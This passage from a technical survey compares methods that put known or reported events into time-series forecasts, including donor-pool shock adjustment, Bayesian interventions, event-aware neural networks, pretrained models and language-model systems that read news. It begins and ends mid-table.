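| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (pretrained network) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

A decision tree predicts the same effect for every value above the largest in its history, which explains much of XGBoost's drop in performance. A linear model can extrapolate beyond that value, but many of the true effects in the benchmark are nonlinear. Ashok and colleagues used the simplest version of both methods without tuning, so a careful analyst could do better.

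Skill falls further when an event changes several inputs at once. On values beyond the range, Claude Opus 4.8 had a skill of about 75% with one input and 19% with five. Its skill rose from 24% to 58% as the history grew from one event towards the maximum of 64. None of these models is likely to help much if a planner has seen only one small fare rise and wants to know the effect of doubling fares, service and parking charges together.

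### Borrowing the effect from past episodes

The rival line's effect has no history on this railway, but other railways have faced new rivals. The statisticians Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, worked out how to borrow such an effect. They call the past cases the donor pool. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose past episodes, in this or other series, that resemble the new event and whose outcomes are already in the data.
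2. Fit an autoregression with a flag for the first period after the shock to each donor series. The flag's coefficient $\hat{\alpha}_i$ estimates the effect in that episode.
3. Combine the estimates into one number. The forecaster can average them equally, give precise estimates more weight, or give more weight to episodes whose circumstances resemble today's.
4. Add the result to the ordinary forecast of the target series.

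To set the similarity weights, the forecaster lists measurable conditions at the time of each shock. Software then finds nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and bring the weighted average of the donors' conditions as close as possible to those of the new event. Suppose two past rivals opened near towns of 20,000 and 100,000 people, and the new one will open near a town of 40,000. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an average of exactly 40,000. If the earlier rivals cut traffic by 10 and 50, the borrowed effect is −20.

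### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

*postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) presents an R package that automates the method. Its main example is the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips. Over the weekend of 7–8 March 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war while the coronavirus was spreading through the United States. A forecaster on Sunday evening knew that a shock had happened but had no price more recent than Friday's.

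The donor pool contains five earlier shocks to the same share, four from the 2008 financial crisis and one from November 2014, when an OPEC decision pushed oil prices down. The package compares conditions on five measures: the S&P 500, the oil price, the value of the dollar, the Treasury bill rate and the VIX. It gives a weight of 0.637 to the shock of 28 November 2014, 0.363 to the shock of 29 September 2008 and zero to the other three. The baseline is a random walk with drift, fitted to 30 trading days.

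| Forecast for Monday 9 March | Price (inflation-adjusted dollars) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without adjustment | 44.73 | 10.66 |
| Equal weights | 39.75 | 5.68 |
| Similarity weights | 39.11 | 5.04 |
| Actual price | 34.07 | – |

The similarity-weighted adjustment is −5.62, a little over half of the correction needed. Weighting by similarity improved on a plain average by only 64 cents.

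Part of the shortfall was unavoidable. In the original analysis of the same day, Lin and Eck estimated the five donor effects at −0.92, −7.06, −5.78, −6.40 and −4.21 dollars, and their unadjusted forecast was 9.87 dollars too high. A weighted average of these effects cannot exceed 7.06 dollars in size, so no choice of weights could have closed the gap. The fall on 9 March was by far the largest in the share's history up to then.

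Because the weekend brought both an oil glut and a collapse in demand, Wang and Eck also split the donors into a supply pool (2014) and a demand pool (2008) and added the two effects. The forecast becomes 33.18, which is 0.89 too low. Multiplying each effect by 0.9 gives 34.33, which is 0.26 too high. Both forecasts are close, but the data up to 6 March give no reason to choose 0.9 over 0.6, or to add the two effects rather than average them. Wang and Eck present the 0.9 as a sensitivity setting, not an estimate.

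### When a borrowed effect lowers the error

Suppose shocks of this type have an average effect $\mu$ and vary around it with variance $\tau^2$. Leaving out the ordinary noise, a forecast that ignores the shock has an expected squared error of $\mu^2 + \tau^2$. A forecast that adds the borrowed effect $\hat{\alpha}$ has

$$\tau^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{\alpha}) + \text{bias}^2$$

where the bias is the difference between the average effect among the donors and the effect to expect in the new case. The $\tau^2$ appears in both, so adjusting helps on average whenever

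$$\mu^2 > \text{Var}(\hat{\alpha}) + \text{bias}^2$$

For a plain average of $n$ independent and precisely measured donor effects, $\text{Var}(\hat{\alpha})$ is $\tau^2/n$. (Lin and Eck print $\tau^2/n^2$ for this case, which contradicts their own formula for weighted averages.) The table applies the rule to the railway, with five donors whose effects have a standard deviation of 15,000 passengers. Squared errors are in (thousands of passengers)².

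| Expected loss to the new rival | Average loss among donors | Error without adjustment | Error with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,825 | 270 |
| 5 | 5 | 250 | 270 |
| 15 | 40 | 450 | 895 |

The method helps a lot when effects are large and consistent, and does slight harm when the typical effect is small compared with its spread. In the last row, the donors were the wrong comparison, perhaps high-speed lines when the new rival is a slow one, and borrowing from them doubles the error. As a rough guide, an adjustment with the right sign improves the forecast as long as it is less than twice the true effect.

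Adding donors does not remove $\tau^2$. With 500 donors, the error in the top row would still be about 225. Lin and Eck's simulation results were consistent with this. With an average effect of about 52, the adjusted forecasts were clearly better when the effects had a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 25, but not reliably better at 50 or 100. Increasing the pool from 5 to 25 donors had no detectable effect on accuracy, though with only 30 simulations per setting, they could have missed modest gains.

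A forecaster can check the method before the outcome arrives by treating each donor in turn as the new event and predicting its effect from the others. With equal weights and the five ConocoPhillips effects, the adjustment would have improved the forecast in four cases. It would have worsened the forecast for the mildest shock, in March 2008, when the effect was −0.92 but the other donors' effects average −5.86. Five cases make this a weak test, but it needs no additional data.

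The choice of donors often matters more than the weights. Wang and Eck also forecast the variance of the daily return on IYG, a fund of US financial shares, for the day after the 2016 presidential election. A pool of one earlier US election and two events around the Brexit referendum gave a forecast of 1.52 thousandths, while a pool of three earlier US elections gave 0.23. The squared return that day was 1.75, and the unadjusted forecast was 0.07. Both pools look reasonable, and a forecaster on election night had to choose between them without knowing the next day's return.

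The package adds the same number to the forecast for every period, so a multi-week forecast treats the effect as a permanent shift in level. For a landslide, the forecaster would also have to borrow the speed of the recovery. Lin and Eck proved their conditions only for forecasts one period ahead in a simple autoregression.

### Telling the model that something will change

When no useful donors exist, the forecaster may still know that next week will be unusual. Mike West and Jeff Harrison, two British statisticians, argued in *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989) that forecasting models must be open to this kind of knowledge, because events go beyond what a model's existing form can represent. They worked with Bayesian dynamic linear models, which keep a running estimate of the level together with a variance that measures how uncertain it is. The simplest has two equations:

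$$y_t = \mu_t + \nu_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + w_t$$

The noise $\nu_t$ has variance $V$ and affects one week only, while $w_t$ moves the level for good. If the level's variance before a new observation is $R$, the model moves its estimate towards that observation by the share

$$A = \frac{R}{R+V}$$

Suppose the railway's level is 100, with $V = 4$ and $R = 1$. The share is 0.2, and the model behaves like exponential smoothing with that weight. A new timetable starts next week, and the planner expects it to change traffic by about 5,000 passengers but doesn't know in which direction. The planner therefore adds $5^2 = 25$ to the level's variance for that week, which raises $R$ to 26 and the share to $26/30 = 0.87$.

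The forecast for next week is still 100, but its 95% interval widens from 95.6–104.4 to 89.3–110.7. If traffic then falls to 90 and stays there, the level changes as follows.

| Weeks with the new timetable | Share, no intervention | Level, no intervention | Share, with intervention | Level, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 98.0 | 0.87 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 96.4 | 0.48 | 90.7 |
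| 3 | 0.20 | 95.1 | 0.35 | 90.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 94.1 | 0.28 | 90.3 |

The share falls back towards 0.2 on its own because each observation reduces the model's uncertainty about the new level. Intercept correction also moves the forecast towards the latest value, but only after an error has appeared, and it keeps passing noise into the forecast until someone turns the correction off.

Raising $R$ does little harm if the new timetable changes nothing. An ordinary noisy week, 2,000 passengers away from normal, would move the level by 1,700 instead of 400, and the error would shrink over the following weeks. The larger risk is treating a one-week event as a lasting one. After a landslide, the planner should raise $V$ for that week instead of $R$, so that the observation has little effect on the estimated level.

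Raising the level's variance by 25 is equivalent to adding a step whose coefficient is probably within 10 of zero. A step estimated without such a prior corresponds to an infinite increase, so the model bases the new level entirely on the first observation after the shock. A planner who has donors can also shift the level by their average effect and raise its variance by the variance of those effects.

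### Adjusting the forecast by hand

In many companies, planners change the software's forecast by hand. They may know of a promotion, a lost customer or a competitor's stock shortage, none of which is in the model.

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues studied planners' adjustments to forecasts in 2009, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to bring larger gains, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which the researchers took as a sign of optimism.

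Planners usually make a large change to a forecast for a definite reason, such as a cancelled order, whereas many small changes may be responses to noise. The study by Fildes and his colleagues compares adjustments that planners chose to make, so it does not show that forcing them to make larger ones would help. A planner who makes only large changes, and only for reasons that the model has no variable for, would avoid much of the damage found in the study. Changing the forecast only for such reasons also prevents double counting, because a planner who adds 20% for a promotion already flagged in the model counts its effect twice.

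## Neural and pretrained models that take event variables as inputs

The German drugstore chain Rossmann released daily sales for 1,115 stores, along with a calendar of promotions and holidays. A planner can adjust a few dozen forecasts by hand, but not that many, whereas a neural network can learn the effect of a promotion from all the stores at once. The network is a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and software adjusts the weights to make its forecasts of past data as accurate as possible.

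### How an event flag enters a network

Networks that accept known-future inputs usually have two parts. An encoder condenses the history into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}_n$. A decoder then combines that list with the input's value on the day to be forecast:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = f(\mathbf{h}_n,\, x_{n+h})$$

A regression with ARIMA errors also fits this description, but its $f$ can only add $\beta x_{n+h}$ to the rest of the forecast. A network's $f$ can also learn interactions between inputs. Suppose $p$ is 1 on promotion days and $s$ is 1 on Saturdays. The function $\max(0,\, p+s-1)$, a typical building block of a network, is 1 only when both flags are on. The network can weight this function to learn an extra effect for Saturday promotions, whereas an ARIMAX forecaster would have to add an interaction term by hand.

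To train such networks, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Lift Out, Kick In*, 2026) cut the Rossmann record into 275,599 windows, each with 364 days of history and 28 days to forecast. They compared networks with different access to the event calendar and measured errors in standard deviations of the training data.

The networks forecast better when they received future events as inputs. Three networks that received only past promotions and holidays had an MAE of about 0.25, the same as the best networks with no event information. Three that also received upcoming ones, including TiDE and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), had an MAE of about 0.16. Some of that gain comes from having each store's closing days in the input, since 17% of the sales figures are zero.

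### Networks with a separate event component

These networks mix the event's effect with everything else, so a user can't easily see how large it is. NeuralProphet models the effect as a separate component of the forecast, alongside a trend, seasonal patterns and an autoregression. The event component has one coefficient for each position relative to the event, such as the day before, the day itself and the day after. The same coefficients apply to every occurrence of the event.

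NBEATSx is a chain of blocks. Each block produces a partial forecast and a "backcast", its reconstruction of part of the history. The network subtracts each backcast from the history and passes the remainder to the next block, then adds up the partial forecasts to get the final forecast. In the version designed to be interpretable, separate groups of blocks handle the trend, the seasonal pattern and the outside variables.

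### Loki: one response function for past and future events

An event in the recent history can distort a forecast even when the calendar for the coming weeks is correct. If a festival raised last week's railway traffic from 100 to 130, the AR(1) with $\phi = 0.6$ carries part of that rise into weeks without a festival. Zhu and colleagues designed a method called Loki to remove past effects before forecasting and add future ones afterwards. It starts from

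$$Y_t = Y^0_t \, \exp(S_t)$$

where $Y^0_t$ is the series without events and $S_t$ is the combined effect of all events on a logarithmic scale. An $S_t$ of 0 changes nothing, 0.26 raises the series by 30% and −0.51 cuts it by 40%.

An event response function calculates $S_t$ from the calendar. In simplified form, for one type of event,

$$S_t = \sum_{\tau} g(\tau)\, d_{t-\tau}, \qquad g(\tau) = \sum_j W_j\, \beta_j(\tau)$$

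Here $d_t$ is the strength of the event on day $t$, and $g(\tau)$ is its effect $\tau$ days later, or earlier if $\tau$ is negative. The curves $\beta_j$ are fixed in advance, so training only has to find the weights $W_j$. One curve is a spike on the day itself, and the others are exponential tails of different lengths on either side of it. A tail after the event is a decaying pulse like Box and Tiao's, and a tail before it can represent customers stocking up. Loki's full function also depends on how far through the event each day falls, and lets the effect be stronger in some stores than in others.

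The forecast takes three steps:

1. Lift out: divide the history by the estimated effect of past events, $X^0_t = X_t \exp(-S_t)$.
2. Forecast: pass the cleaned history to a backbone, which can be any of several forecasting networks, to obtain $\hat{Y}^0_t$.
3. Kick in: multiply by the effect of scheduled events, $\hat{Y}_t = \hat{Y}^0_t \exp(S_t)$.

Suppose a festival raises railway traffic by 30% and leaves it 10% higher the week after. One took place last week and another will take place in three weeks. With the AR(1) as the backbone, the forecasts are:

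| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) on the original history | 118.0 | 110.8 | 106.5 |
| AR(1) on the cleaned history | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplier for events | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Final forecast | 110 | 100 | 130 |

Nobody can observe the series without events, so training uses only the error of the final forecast. The same response function appears in the first and third steps, so a wrong estimate of it usually harms the forecast twice. To check whether the function finds real effects, Zhu and colleagues added artificial events of known size to two datasets. On ride-hailing data, the error in the estimated future effects was 0.023, compared with 0.328 when assuming no effect.

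This worked because the artificial effects were percentages. When the effects were fixed amounts instead, the error was 0.100, compared with 0.025 for a version of Loki that adds and subtracts. Multiplication also fails when an event stops a series completely. If a landslide cuts traffic to zero, multiplying by any number in the first step still gives zero, so the gap stays in the history.

### ARIMAX against networks on five datasets

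Zhu and colleagues compared Loki with 18 other methods on ride-hailing, Beijing taxi flows, US retail sales (M5), Rossmann sales and Seoul bicycle rentals. AutoARIMA-X fits a regression with ARIMA errors to each series separately. The table gives the MAE for six of the methods, with the best of the five history-only networks in the first column.

| Dataset | Best history-only network | AutoARIMA-X | NeuralProphet | NBEATSx | TFT | Loki |
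|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | 0.162 | 0.461 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.157 |
| Beijing taxis | 0.126 | 0.172 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| M5 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.096 |
| Rossmann | 0.248 | 0.193 | 0.205 | 0.177 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Seoul bicycles | 0.505 | 0.584 | 1.237 | 0.516 | 0.331 | 0.324 |

Promotions and closures drive much of the Rossmann series. AutoARIMA-X, which takes them as inputs, beat all five history-only networks on that dataset, even though it is a simpler model. On the other four datasets it lost to the best history-only network, and on three of them it lost to all five.

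The results depend partly on the error measure. By squared error, AutoARIMA-X also beat every history-only network on the Seoul data. On ride-hailing, its squared error was 29.4, compared with about 0.22 for the history-only networks, so a few of its forecasts must have been very far off. The researchers fitted it once and reused the coefficients for every later window, and refitting might have prevented some of those failures.

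Loki had the lowest MAE on all five datasets, 2% to 12% below the next best method. The difference was statistically significant only on ride-hailing and Rossmann. The M5 test has a single forecast origin, and the Seoul test period contains only three holidays. All models with future inputs received the weather as later recorded, so the results on the datasets with weather inputs are partly ex-post.

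Tests that removed parts of Loki suggest that most of its gain on Rossmann came from adding future effects. The backbone alone had an MAE of 0.187. Cleaning the history without adding future effects gave 0.189, adding future effects without cleaning gave 0.148, and doing both gave 0.136. On the Beijing taxi data, adding future effects without cleaning raised the MAE from the backbone's 0.123 to 0.180, while doing both lowered it to 0.113.

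Cleaning matters most just after an event. In one check, at least 93% of the history-only networks' taxi forecasts wrongly continued the holiday pattern after the Qingming holiday in April 2016, compared with 14% of Loki's. AutoARIMA-X almost never made this mistake, but its MAE in the 24 hours after events was higher than Loki's (0.189 versus 0.118).

The method also depends heavily on a correct calendar. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the recorded dates of Rossmann promotions and school holidays by up to two days and public holidays by up to one, Loki's error roughly doubled to about 0.28, which is worse than the best network with no event information.

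### Pretrained networks that use inputs in context

Loki and the other networks in that comparison must be trained on the data they will forecast. A time series foundation model is already trained on many other series. Some of these models can use outside variables only after extra training, but Amazon's Chronos-2 needs none. *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that the model accepts outside variables with or without known future values, including categories such as the type of promotion.

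The user gives Chronos-2 the target's history and each input's values over the history and, if known, over the forecast horizon. The model divides every series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. It then alternates between two kinds of attention, an operation that updates each patch with a weighted average of information from other patches. According to *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the model, time attention combines patches within one series, and group attention combines patches across the target and its inputs at the same point in time.

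In the railway example, a future patch of the strike flag could use information from earlier patches in which the flag was on. Group attention connects those patches to the traffic in the same weeks. The model can therefore estimate the strike's effect from the supplied history without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Google's TimesFM 3 also accepts outside variables in this way.

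A model that accepts outside variables may not forecast better with them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, deleted the outside variables or related series from the data given to several foundation models and measured how the error changed. In most cases it hardly changed or even fell. One of the few clear benefits was for TimesFM 2.5, whose MASE was 0.41 lower with an outside variable than without it.

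The researchers also strengthened features of real series, such as the trend or the response to an outside variable, and compared the change in each forecast with the change in the true values. TimesFM 3 had the lowest forecast error on most features but poorly followed a strengthened trend, which a straight line followed best. Extra training can improve these responses. Training Chronos-2 only to respond correctly cut its response error by 21% but raised its forecast error by 12%. Training it both to respond correctly and to forecast accurately cut the response error by 20% and the forecast error by 4%.

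### When the input takes a value it has never had

WhatIf-Bench directly tests in-context forecasting on simulated series to which Ashok and colleagues add event effects by formula. At least the first 40% of each history contains no events, so a model can learn the normal pattern. Each event then multiplies the inputs by factors between 0.1 and 8. When the future event uses new values, they lie well outside the earlier range, for instance 5 to 12 above the largest earlier factor.

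The models' skill relative to a last-value forecast ranged from 48% to 85% on repeated input values and from −7% to 50% on new ones. The table gives each model's skill on all tasks, its skill when an event sets five inputs to new values at once, and the time it took per series.

| Model | All tasks | Five inputs at new values | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 72.5% | 19% | 270 |
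| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 70.0% | 15% | 355 |
| t0-gamma (pretrained network) | 64.5% | 27% | 0.04 |
| TimesFM 3 (pretrained network) | 61.6% | 19% | 0.4 |
| TS-ICL (pretrained network) | 61.3% | −12% | 0.08 |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | −50% | 0.002 |

The language models led overall, even though they received the numbers as text with placeholder names and so could not use knowledge of roads or pumps. Their lead disappeared when five inputs changed at once. Chronos-2 scored 50.8% overall, and its skill on new values rose from 6% to 35% as the number of past events grew from one to 64.

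These results come from series with no random noise in the event effects and no irrelevant inputs, so real data would probably be harder. However, some of the new values are so extreme that a planner would rarely ask about them.

### Why a straight line fails outside the range

Within the range of the history, a straight line and a curve can give similar forecasts. Beyond that range the forecasts diverge, and the history has no observations to show which is right. One of WhatIf-Bench's traffic formulas reduces the flow of vehicles when drivers leave longer gaps. If the gap is $f$ times its normal length, with $f$ at least 2, the flow is $2.2/f^{1.5}$ times its normal level.

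Suppose the normal flow is 100 vehicles and the history contains equal numbers of observations at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the normal gap. The least-squares line through them is $101.1 - 12.6f$. The table compares its forecasts with the formula, including at 16 times the normal gap, which does not occur in the history.

| Gap, as a multiple of normal | Actual flow | Straight line | Last value repeated |
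|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 100 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 50.6 | 100 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 16 | 3.4 | −100.9 | 100 |

At a gap of 8, the line's error is about 10 and the repeated value's is 90, so the line's skill is 89%. At a gap of 16, the line predicts −101 vehicles. Its error is 104, compared with 97 for the repeated value, and its skill falls to −8%. The line can extrapolate, but here it extends an average slope past the point where the curve has almost levelled off.

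A decision tree would do well in this example because it would keep predicting 9.7, but it fails when the effect accelerates. Another traffic formula adds $6\,(e^{1.1(f-1)} - 1)$ to the delay, which is about 13,000 at a factor of 8 and 88 million at a factor of 16. Neither a line nor a tree fitted to the history would predict more than a tiny fraction of either amount. Some of the low scores on new values therefore reflect how steep the formulas are.

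In the benchmark, linear regression ended at −7% on new values because it started low. XGBoost and TS-ICL lost slightly more points but finished above zero. Linear regression started low partly because Ashok and colleagues' version predicts each step only from that step's inputs. It does not use the target's past or the time of day, so it misses the daily cycle even when it estimates the event's effect correctly.

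Linear regression can forecast worse when it has more past events to learn from. With one past event, the input has only two values if it moves in a single step, and a line can match the average at both. With many events, the input can take more values, and the line has to compromise between them. The traffic formulas make this especially hard because halving an input has the same effect as multiplying it by 2.5. In the first formula, flow is highest at the normal gap and falls on both sides, a shape that a line can't fit. On the traffic tasks, linear regression's skill on repeated values was 80% with the fewest past events and 5% with the most. On the water networks, where events only raise the inputs, it rose from 24% to 39%.

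The −7% also depends on how the benchmark averages across tasks. It divides the model's error on each task by the repeated value's error, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. A model that halves the repeated value's error on one task and doubles it on another therefore has a skill of zero. Linear regression beat the repeated value on 56% of the tasks with new values, but on average it lost by more than it won by.

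### A treatment that appears for the first time

*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tests six foundation models, again without training them on the data, on 88,476 series in which the future input is either familiar or new. The new inputs are of three kinds: a number outside its past range (such as a higher drug dose), a switch from one treatment to another, and a treatment given to a patient who has had none before.

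The series come from four sources:

- A simulator of tumour growth under radiotherapy and chemotherapy.
- River flow at German gauging stations, forecast from the flow upstream.
- Blood pressure in intensive care patients, with drugs or ventilation as the treatment.
- A simulated outcome built on real intensive care records.

The error measure divides the root mean squared forecast error by the typical one-step change in the history, so a value of 1 means the error is about as large as that change. The table shows the results for Chronos-2. A dash marks a combination the benchmark does not include.

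| Source | Familiar values | Number out of range | Switch of treatment | First treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.92 | 30.83 |
| River flow | 1.06 | 1.90 (moderate), 5.41 (extreme) | – | – |
| Blood pressure | 0.80 | – | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Simulated outcome | 1.55 | – | 1.59 | 2.77 |

Novelty raised the error in 52 of the 54 comparisons across the six models. Chronos-2 had the lowest errors on the river data, while models that treat each time step as a row in a table did better on the patient data.

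The increases are not all comparable. When upstream flow goes far beyond its usual range, the river is probably in flood and harder to forecast by any method. On the tumour data, the error for a first treatment was 24 to 57 times the error for familiar values. But the error is divided by the one-step change, which is small because untreated tumours in the simulator grow smoothly, and this makes the scaled error large. The familiar cases also include no matching group of histories without treatment.

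The direction of the forecasts is a clearer sign of failure. Chronos-2 correctly predicted whether the tumour would grow or shrink at only 37% of the steps after a first treatment, which is worse than tossing a coin. Forecasts that continued the untreated growth would produce this pattern.

The history has no information about the treatment's effect, as with the lockdown column in early 2020. Pretraining on other series does not help if the model receives only numbers, with nothing to identify the column as radiotherapy. Pan and colleagues suggest retrieving other series in which the same treatment occurred, much as Lin and Eck borrow effects from donor episodes, or giving the model a written description of the treatment and its expected effect.

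## Language models that read event reports and adjust the forecast

Chronos-2 can estimate the effect of a strike flag from earlier strikes, but somebody has to notice the strike and fill in the flag. A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take the newspaper article as input. It can use details such as when the line will reopen, which a news index would lose by reducing the article to a count or a tone score.

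### Four steps from an article to a forecast

Most systems of this kind work in four steps:

1. Software searches for articles about the series that appeared before the forecast origin.
2. A language model discards the irrelevant ones.
3. The model reasons about each remaining event, to decide whether it will raise or lower the series, by how much, and for how long.
4. Either the language model writes out the future values itself, or a numerical model corrects its own forecast to match the language model's conclusions.

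Suppose a numerical model forecasts 100,000 railway passengers for each of the next three weeks, and a newspaper reports that a landslide will close the line for part of next week. A language model might cut next week's forecast by 40% and leave the other two unchanged, giving 60,000, 100,000 and 100,000. The article gives the dates of the closure and makes it clear that traffic will fall, but it doesn't give the size of the drop. The 40% has to come from earlier closures in the language model's input, further training on this railway's records, or information about closures elsewhere in its original training text.

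*TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a numerical model, Chronos-2, to produce the forecast because language models handle long series of digits poorly. A language model first writes an instruction that states the period, direction, shape and relative size of the event's effect, and Chronos-2 conditions its forecast on that instruction.

### From News to Forecast

*From News to Forecast* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats forecasting as text completion, and several later systems build on it. To continue the series 123 with 456, a language model estimates the probability of a 4, then of a 5 after the 4, then of a 6. The prompt also includes news articles, weather and calendar details, which change those probabilities. The researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on past series paired with past news.

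OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo chose the articles. It listed the influences on the series, sorted the news by the direction and duration of its likely effect, and gave a reason for each choice. After Llama 2 was trained, GPT-4 Turbo compared the forecasts with the actual values in a validation sample, looked for news it had missed and rewrote its selection rules for the next round.

The table shows how news changed the RMSE, relative to the same model with the same prompt but no news.

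| Series | All retrieved news | Selected news |
|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | +21% | −17% |
| Exchange rates | +12% | −13% |
| Californian road traffic | +10% | −5% |
| Bitcoin price | +4% | −5% |

Unselected news made every forecast worse. The researchers suggest that long prompts lower the model's performance and that irrelevant articles supply false causes.

The last column makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it shows the best round of selection for each series: the fourth for electricity, the third for traffic and the second for the other two. After the first round, the selected news cut the electricity error by only 7% and raised the bitcoin error by 6%. If the researchers picked the rounds by these same scores, a forecaster who had to choose a round in advance would do worse.

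On electricity, the system had a lower RMSE than all ten of the other forecasting models, which received no news, and was 10% below the best of them. On traffic, eight of the ten had a lower RMSE than the system, perhaps because state and world news rarely mentions a jam on a particular Californian road.

### Fitting long articles into the prompt

A policy briefing or an incident report can be longer than the prompt allows. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, shorten articles according to how much the forecast depends on them. They measure an article's importance by

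$$\frac{\text{RMSE}_{\text{heavily shortened}} - \text{RMSE}_{\text{lightly shortened}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{no news}}}$$

and train a small language model to predict this score from the article's text. The system then merges the articles one by one into a summary and keeps more of those with high scores. A further model ranks candidate articles when a round of error analysis calls for more news. With this ranking, the system reached a target accuracy in 1.67 steps on average, compared with 2.22 without it.

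On the same four kinds of series, the system's RMSE was 23% below that of the best history-only model for bitcoin and 17% below it for exchange rates. For electricity and traffic, which follow regular daily and weekly patterns, the reduction was less than 1%.

The researchers' own test overstates how much the news helps. Removing the news made the exchange-rate error almost five times as large, at 28.7 compared with 5.9. Most of that increase reflects how badly this language model forecasts from numbers alone, since the history-only models in the same paper had errors between 7 and 9.

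### SEER: learning from past forecast errors

*SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses past errors differently. It never retrains the language model and improves only through written notes, which it adds to the prompt.

During a learning period, SEER moves through past forecast origins in order. At each one it searches for news, makes a forecast and compares it with the outcome. The language model then writes two kinds of notes. A search memory records events the search missed and articles that turned out to be noise, and it guides later searches. A knowledge base records cause-and-effect rules, which help when the model had the right articles but reasoned from them incorrectly. When either grows too long, the model merges similar entries.

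Both sets of notes contain only what was known at each date, and the researchers freeze them before the test begins. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains the danger of letting in later information. A model that has learned from events up to June is no longer forecasting from January, even if the question is dated January.

SEER also keeps an article only if two fact-checking models agree that it is authentic and agree on when it appeared. This filter comes from *LEAF*, a set of forecasting tests by Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026). When 47 experts checked 500 cases, they found that 8.6% of the cases revealed information from after the forecast origin without the filter, compared with 1.6% with it.

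One SEER forecast starts from May 2025, when the price of a 64-gigabyte memory module had stayed between $211 and $230 for nine months. News reports said that manufacturers were moving capacity to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and SEER's knowledge base contained a rule for this kind of squeeze on the supply of ordinary memory. SEER multiplied the May price by 1.78 for the next quarter and that result by 1.43 for the quarter after, raising the forecast from about $230 to $409 and then $585. Memory prices did surge over the following months.

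The table gives the MAE of SEER with Claude Opus 4.8 as its language model. The first column shows the best of 15 other forecasting models on each task.

| Task | Best other model | Claude, no news | Claude with news | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory prices, 6 months | 294 | 377 | 288 | 240 |
| Memory prices, 9 months | 318 | 422 | 373 | 292 |
| SSD (solid-state drive) prices, 6 months | 211 | 247 | 235 | 194 |
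| SSD prices, 9 months | 323 | 367 | 297 | 286 |
| City temperatures, 7 days | 2.95 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.55 |
| Electricity demand, 7 days | 1,612 | 1,642 | 1,620 | 1,473 |

SEER also predicted whether a share would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the best other model and about 33% for random guessing.

The rules seem to matter more than the improved searches. Averaged over all seven tasks, SEER improved on Claude with news by 10.5%, but by 0.9% without the knowledge base. The researchers repeated this comparison with three other language models, and for all four models the interval for the improvement from the search memory alone included zero.

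The price results are less certain than their intervals imply, because the researchers calculated the intervals by resampling products, which treats 20 memory products and 10 drives as separate evidence. All of them went through the same surge, so the results in effect cover one event. The gain on temperatures may come from the official weather forecast, which can appear in news published before the forecast origin.

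### ReasonCast: deciding whether to adjust at all

SEER's language model uses whatever news passes the filter, even in an uneventful week. In *ReasonCast*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) first decide whether the news should change the forecast. They work at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and forecast daily sales of product categories a week ahead.

A small version of Chronos-2 makes a forecast without any text. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then looks at that forecast, its uncertainty and the list of events, and takes one of three actions:

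- Skip leaves the numerical forecast exactly as it was.
- Basic uses the event information already in the input.
- Tool looks up more evidence or statistics first.

The researchers do not allow Skip during holidays and large sales. For the other two actions, the language model fills in a form with the main event, its relevance, the direction and shape of its effect, and multipliers for the period and the peak.

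The form changes the forecast in two ways. It alters the numerical model's internal representation of the series, which mainly affects the shape, and it multiplies the result by

$$\exp(\beta\, g\, \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the shift derived from the form, $\beta$ is a fixed scale and $g$ is a gate that sets how far to trust the text in this case. Suppose the forecast is 100 units a day, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. A gate of 0.8 raises the forecast to 149, and a gate of 0.2 raises it only to 111. The gate tends to open wider when the numerical forecast is uncertain.

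The researchers trained the language model in three stages. It first learned to fill in the form correctly, then to match the direction, shape and size of past effects. In the final stage, they rewarded it for lowering the forecast error and penalized it for using tools and for making the forecast worse than the one without text. The full training reduced the share of forecasts that the text made worse from 24% to 15%.

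The test covers 15,696 sales series in 15 separate weeks between November 2025 and May 2026. The error metric is total absolute error as a percentage of total sales.

| Weeks | Chronos-2 small as released | Chronos-2 small trained on the sales data | ReasonCast |
|---|---|---|---|
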